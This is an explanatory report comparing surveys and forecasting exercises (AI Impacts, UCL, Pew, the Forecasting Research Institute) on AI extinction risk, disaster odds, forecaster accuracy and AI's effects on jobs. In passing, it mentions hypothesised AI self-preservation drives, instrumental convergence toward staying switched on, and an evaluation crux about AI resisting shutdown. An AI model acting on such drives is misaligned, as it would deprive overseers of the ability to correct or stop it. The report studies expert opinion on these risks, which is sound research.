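Only a small minority of these researchers brought up existential risk by name (about 3%) or some worry about advanced AI or keeping AI under control (roughly a tenth).

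### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is the probability a typical person gives. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% but name fake videos as her main worry because she is certain that AI is already spreading them. If every researcher thought like her, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that existential risk was nobody's main worry.

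AI Impacts' respondents answered a similar question much like UCL's did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked just below the middle. These respondents belong to the same sample whose median estimate for the chance of extinction or something like it was 5%.

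In UCL's survey, 77% of researchers ticked misinformation when they could choose as many harms as they liked, but only 8.8% named it when they had to choose one. Similarly, 65% ticked the use of personal data, but only 4.0% named privacy as their one thing. So a worry can be eight to sixteen times as common as its share of the top spots. If existential risk followed the same pattern, between 30% and 55% of researchers would tick it on a list. There is no particular reason why it should, but the 3% figure is a poor measure of how many researchers worry about extinction at all.

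A 5% chance of everyone dying is by most standards far worse than fake news, so a person who weighed harms by both likelihood and severity would put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't. Perhaps they think the danger is distant, or the "extremely bad" outcomes they have in mind fall well short of extinction. Perhaps they worry about what they see in their daily work. Or perhaps they gave the 5% figure to answer a survey question and don't really believe it. The UCL survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't collect probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its question about concern doesn't separate how likely people think a scenario is from how disastrous they think it would be.

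Both teams claim more than their figures support. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the open question that researchers tend to view AI as a "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, although half of the same respondents think AGI is inevitable. The full title of Karanam's article is a question followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not". That answer assumes that researchers who didn't name a risk aren't concerned about it, but 96% didn't name privacy, and that doesn't show they are unconcerned about privacy. Karanam adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

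AI Impacts makes the opposite mistake by treating probability estimates as evidence of concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says its results suggest that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". Its extinction questions show that many researchers assign a substantial probability to extinction, but not whether they worry about it or would give up anything to prevent it. Their lukewarm answers about working on Russell's problem today suggest that many wouldn't.

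An easy way to find out more would be to ask the same researchers both questions, with half naming their top worry first and half giving a probability first. The two existing samples differ in date and make-up, though AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a round from 2024, the same year as UCL's.

Researchers can want caution without naming extinction as their main fear. In the UCL survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers were optimistic but thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

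A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had similar results. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of its 475 respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the reverse. The wording favored the first option, since few people would endorse an unacceptable balance. The survey also found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the 51% in the UCL survey who called AGI inevitable, since researchers can expect it to come from another method or a long time from now. Both surveys predate most of the recent progress, and UCL did its fieldwork before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

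### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

None of these surveys explains why researchers disagree so much. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* proposes that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and got 111 replies. About two thirds of the replies came from academics, and ten came from AI safety researchers.

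Respondents rated nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two camps. One camp sees future AI as a tool that we can always switch off, and thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Respondents mostly agreed on some points, with 77% saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample apparently agreed with both statements. A person could hold both views by thinking that the danger deserves attention but that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

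Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew such ideas better were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

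Field infers from this that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23. The strongest reported correlation between safety knowledge and these beliefs was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers (0.30²). Familiarity with the best-known idea, the alignment problem, made hardly any difference. Familiarity with any of the ideas also had little to do with whether people thought researchers should be concerned, with a highest correlation of 0.09.

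Much of the link between knowing safety terms and worrying about AI may come from the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a Cambridge AI safety fellowship he took part in. They know the terms from their work and are far more worried than the others. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A rough calculation from these averages gives a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. That is stronger than the correlation for knowing instrumental convergence, so the safety researchers, about ten people, could account for most of the link. Recomputing the correlations without them would show whether any link remains.

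Worry about AI could also lead researchers to read about its risks, rather than the reverse. Someone who already fears that AI will escape human control has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than someone who thinks the idea is science fiction. Similarly, AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave higher odds of extinction, but they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

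In an experiment within Field's survey, each person read a randomly chosen passage between two rounds of rating the statements. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the reading had any effect. One would expect some effect if learning the arguments is what makes experts worry, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took only five minutes, which is a poor substitute for years of exposure to a subject.

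Field's data could be used about equally well to argue the opposite, that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning topic, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as those for safety knowledge. This argument would be no better than Field's, because people choose what to study in both cases.

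A convincing test would have to remove that choice. Researchers could offer machine-learning students a semester-long course on AI safety, admit half of the applicants by lottery, and compare the two groups a year later. The result would still hold only for students curious enough to apply.

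## Experts, forecasters and the public asked the same questions

Two surveys can disagree simply because their questions were worded differently. Pew Research Center avoided that problem in 2024 by asking AI experts and the American public the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute does this regularly, and it also asks superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but they also think a serious AI disaster is much more likely than the public does.

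### Pew's paired surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between mid-August and the end of October. The adults came from Pew's random panel. Pew drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and accepted those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of AI experts as a whole, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

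| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
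| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

Experts outside Pew's sample were also optimistic, with 54% of the researchers in University College London's survey that summer seeing more benefits than risks. Experts are optimistic even though they worry about false information and bias as much as the public does. Majorities of both groups fear that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI, and most people in each group want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The two groups differ mainly over AI's benefits and its effects on jobs and human connection.

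Male and female experts also differed. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. Men were also more likely to be more excited than concerned (53% against 30%) and to expect a personal benefit (81% against 64%). The overall figure of 56% expecting AI to be good for the country implies that about three quarters of the experts were men (0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 56). With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. The gap with the public would still be large, because only 22% of men and 12% of women in the general population expected a positive impact, roughly a third of the expert figures.

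Experts' trust in companies also varied by employer. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

Pew has since repeated the survey only with the public. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on society over 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. In June, 71% expected fewer jobs, according to Pew Research Center. That 71% and the experts' 39% come from surveys nearly two years apart, so they are not directly comparable, and the experts' views may have changed too.

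### What the expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

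The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash caused by AI could meet it. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5). Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

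The panel also forecast the likelihood of a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. Experts answered once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

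The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a rapid scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

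The experts' 2% forecast assumes slow progress and their 10% forecast assumes rapid progress, so neither is their overall forecast. When the panel began in 2025, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of matching reality best, the moderate one 49% and the slow one 28%. The overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4% if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress (0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2), and about 8% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress (0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 2). This range is rough because it mixes means with medians and uses scenario probabilities from 2025. It is also a forecast of mass death rather than extinction, so it can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%.

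Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get that big. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, and experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, and roughly 30% under slow progress. These shares depend partly on which catastrophes are counted as AI disasters. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, so a pandemic might count as an AI disaster if terrorists used AI to design the virus. Others considered the dangers unrelated to AI substantial.

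### Why the public is gloomier but expects fewer disasters

Pew and LEAP surveyed different people, so the contrast between pessimism and low disaster estimates could come from comparing two samples. But a few weeks before the disaster questions, LEAP's eighth wave asked its own respondents about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results, shown here with the disaster forecast from wave nine.

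| LEAP, April–June 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year for AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected importance of AI in 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

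The reversal therefore appears within one panel, though it is milder. LEAP's experts are about as positive as Pew's, but its public is far more positive, at 42% compared with 16% or 17%. People who agree to make repeated forecasts about AI may view it more favorably than most people do. Many of Pew's respondents also chose a middle answer, with 44% in February 2026 calling AI's impact on society neither positive nor negative.

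Each group's answers are internally consistent. An expert can expect an AI disaster by 2050 and still expect AI to make the country better overall, just as most people think cars do more good than harm even though road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A member of the public can expect no such disaster and still think AI will make life worse through lost jobs, fake videos and lonelier people. This consistency doesn't explain why experts lean one way and the public the other.

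One possible explanation is the form of the question. A broad question about AI's impact may mostly measure people's mood, while a question about a specific event makes them think about what could happen. The contrast with other polls supports this. In the 2025 Yahoo poll, 53% of Americans called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, but the median member of LEAP's public gave a 35% chance to a disaster that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The LEAP question had a deadline and the samples differ, but those differences probably don't explain the whole contrast.

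Pew's results on jobs suggest that asking a specific question isn't enough to make experts the gloomier group. The public was gloomier than experts about jobs in general, but experts were gloomier about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer of them compared with 33% of the public. For musicians, teachers and doctors, which are just as specific, the public remained gloomier. Experts were probably gloomier only where they expected more from the technology than the public did, as with self-driving vehicles.

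Personal benefit doesn't fully explain the experts' views. Three quarters of Pew's experts expected to gain from AI, and many earn their living from it, which may well make them optimistic about its effect on the country. But the same interest should also lead them to play down disasters, and they don't. Superforecasters need not have any connection with AI, yet they were the most positive group on the panel and also gave the highest chance of a disaster.

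Unfamiliarity with probabilities probably plays some part. People who aren't used to giving percentages may avoid both ends of the scale, and so overestimate rare events and underestimate likely ones. The public's answers fit this pattern when compared with the superforecasters'. In the institute's earlier survey, college graduates gave AI extinction a median probability of 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure, whereas LEAP's public gave the smaller disaster half the superforecasters' figure. The pattern doesn't hold when the public is compared with experts, who gave higher numbers in both surveys.

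The best-supported explanation is that the public expects AI to be weaker than experts do. The public expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks seven years later than experts do. It also ranks AI lower on statistician Nate Silver's importance scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. The average member of the public places AI not far above level 7. The experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress imply that a weaker AI would cause fewer disasters.

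A weaker AI would also bring fewer benefits, which would help explain the pessimism. The everyday harms that people dislike don't depend on AI getting much better, but benefits such as a cure for cancer might. About 73% of LEAP's experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58% and 37%. Nearly equal shares, 68% of experts and 67% of the public, expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

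The institute could test this by comparing members of the public who expect rapid progress with experts who expect the same. If the two groups give the disaster about the same probability, beliefs about the technology account for most of the gap. If the public group still says 35%, some other factor is contributing.

### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters and AI experts are close together on the smaller disaster, but they were far apart on extinction in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October of that year, before ChatGPT's release, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and existential risk made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay for accuracy, so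 for those the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

| Median chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only, in the expert column) | 3% | 0.38% |

"Extinction" here included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. It did not include a permanent loss of control, so the question was narrower than AI Impacts' question. Some participants argued that extinction would be logistically difficult, because killing nearly everyone would mean hunting down people in deserts, jungles and remote islands who posed no threat to an AI.

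*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. It also reports that people who gave a high risk for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Worried forecasters therefore differ from calm ones partly in how much they expect disaster in general, which has nothing to do with knowledge of AI.

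The experts weren't a typical group either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). A commenter on the announcement guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which is plausible, but nobody measured it.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. In a closing questionnaire, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'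 without this assumption and six times with it.

Participants barely changed their minds over four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by events. In support, the researchers note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how much AI risk others would forecast.

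Participants had more mundane explanations. One said comment threads were a poor format for such complex subjects and had wanted video calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames. If the format was the problem, a smaller and more intensive exchange should have done better.

### Eight weeks of sceptics and worriers

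In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

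Participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast how likely an "existential catastrophe" was by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the concerned group's estimate had gone from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The sceptics' arguments explain little of the concerned group's drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to politicians and the public becoming more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

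The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards.

The organisers also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. If she is consistent, the average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41). The further apart the two estimates are, the more she would learn from the answer.

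The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether tests by the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, would show before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous autonomous abilities, including the ability to resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. For the median pair of participants, the organisers expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

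The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including huge falls in population or well-being. The median sceptic then put the chance at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. The sceptics largely accepted that AI could go very badly, but they expected superhuman AI to take longer, thought AI would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought killing everyone would remain hard, and trusted society more to respond.

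The two groups' points rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither assumption is silly, and no event before 2030 is likely to refute either.

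A forecaster can give a low probability of disaster and still want governments to act. One participant on the sceptical side wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to four results that AI later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

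| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, though they too gave each result less than an even chance. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They had expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

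Neither did especially well. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend, although taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The college graduates who stood in for the public did much worse and would have ranked around the third percentile of tournament participants. Their lower accuracy is a reason to give less weight to the public's 35% than to the experts' 62%.

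The tournament doesn't support trusting the experts' 3% estimate for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all participants, accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Test scores measure how fast AI is improving, but extinction also depends on what goals AI systems have and how people respond. Faster progress should still make the sceptics somewhat more worried, by their own reasoning. The superforecasters' estimates after assuming AGI by 2070 suggest a rise to around 1%, far below the concerned group's 20%.

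Superforecasters' average rating of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.39 points between LEAP's first wave in summer 2025 and its eighth in spring 2026, about twice the experts' rise of 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts do.

The panellists may still be too cautious. In spring 2026, they forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

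The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters put it at 1%.

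## What economists and AI specialists expect for jobs

Economists are much less sure than the public that AI will reduce the number of jobs. Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, while most of the prominent economists on a University of Chicago panel are uncertain whether it will raise unemployment substantially. Economists asked for numerical forecasts expect the share of adults who work or look for work to decline slowly, and they attribute little of the decline to AI unless AI advances very fast.

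### A slow decline

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of expert opinion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts about the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

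One of its main measures was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Someone who loses a job and looks for another still counts as participating, but someone who stops looking or retires early doesn't. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. Respondents first gave an overall forecast based on everything they expected to happen, including AI, and then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

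| Median forecast of US participation | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

All four groups expect participation to fall, but by less than two points by 2030. Economists attribute most of the fall to causes other than AI. If AI progress is slow, their median forecast is 61.5% for 2030 and 59.2% for 2050, only 0.5 and 0.9 points above their overall forecasts. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over, so those differences equal about 1.4 million people in 2030 and 2.4 million in 2050.

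Population ageing, the obvious other cause, may not explain the whole decline in labour force participation. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation to be about 62% in 2050, three percentage points higher than the economists expect even with slow AI progress. The economists may have extended the downward trend of the past two decades, which the survey showed them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too heavily on those figures.

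A lower participation rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because the population is growing. A fall in participation from 62% to 58.3% would leave the workforce the same size if the adult population grew by about 6%. An economist who shares the median forecast could therefore tell Pew Research Center, without contradiction, that AI will make "not much difference" to the number of jobs.

Members of the public forecast higher labor force participation in 2050 than economists did, although 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. The public forecasters were volunteers from an online panel who saw decades of data before answering, which helps to explain the difference. People could also forecast a small fall in participation whether or not they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

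The expert sample is small and unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and recruited 121, or 2.5%, a smaller share than in any of the large surveys of AI researchers. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only 35% were from North America. The researchers corrected for experience and region, but couldn't correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend a working day on the survey and people who weren't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes the participants as "leading economists", though only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

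### Where the ten million jobs come from

Economists in the study gave a 14% chance on average to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They gave moderate progress a 47% chance and slow progress 39%. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall to 55% by 2050. The annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer American women had paid jobs.

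Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The rate was 62% in February 2026. It drops by 7 points to 55% with rapid progress, and by 2.8 points to 59.2% with slow progress. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. Applied to 270 million people, that is about 11 million, which they round down because the method is rough. By their own figures, however, AI accounts for 60% of the fall (4.2 ÷ 7).

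The 10 million is therefore the gap between two possible versions of 2050, not a drop from today's number of jobs. It may also include people who stop working because they can afford to. With rapid progress, economists expect the median household to earn $100,000 a year in 2050 after inflation, compared with $93,175 in their overall forecast. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, up from 71% in 2023.

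Economists see a one-in-seven chance of very rapid AI progress, and in that case they expect about 10 million fewer people in the workforce in 2050 than if progress is slow. Headlines tend to leave out this condition. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives it in the article but not in the title.

Economists are also very unsure what would happen in that case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists' median range for participation in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The low end would mean about 45 million fewer people in the workforce than at today's rate, while the high end is no lower than the rate the economists already expect for 2030.

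The 14% may already be out of date. In February 2026, the institute's regular panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, though its economic forecasts were much the same.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Economists can disagree about jobs because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. In 2025 Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote this claim, but they tested it and reached the opposite conclusion.

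They treated each economist's forecast as a range of possible outcomes and combined the ranges. They then divided the variance, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, into four parts. The results for participation were as follows.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given speed of AI progress | 85.2% | 56.7% |
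| Disagreement between economists about that outcome | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed of progress | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed of progress | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about how fast AI will progress explains almost none of the variation in economists' forecasts of labor force participation, because they don't expect speed to make an enormous difference. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% with rapid progress and 59% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their average forecasts are 58.6% and 57.8%, less than a point apart. Their forecasts would differ far more if one expected people who lost their jobs to AI to find new ones and the other expected them to leave the workforce for good.

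The result for 2050 is weaker than it looks, because the three speeds of progress describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress, so it can't detect disagreement over which is more likely. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have pictured different kinds of AI under the same label, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots.

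The first of these problems hardly affects the 2030 forecasts, which also show far more disagreement about the economy than about speed. The written reasons economists gave fit this result. Economists who forecast modest growth most often explained that new technologies take time to spread, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Someone who finds that convincing will expect small effects by 2030 however good the AI is.

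### What each group would do about it

Participants also said whether they supported several policies, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress.

| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, worth up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits at 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
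| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Retraining is the most popular policy in every group. The groups split over a job guarantee, which the public is four times as likely as economists to support. The public forecasts higher labor force participation than economists do, so gloomier expectations can't explain its greater support. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, but 57% of them still opposed it. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two percentage points.

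Economists and voters could therefore give similar forecasts about the future of work in a survey and still disagree strongly about what the government should do.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, as in 2016, AI researchers expected the automation of every occupation to come much later than the automation of every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 among the 1,714 researchers asked about tasks, and by 2116 among the 774 asked about occupations.

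Both versions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". The two dates were still 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

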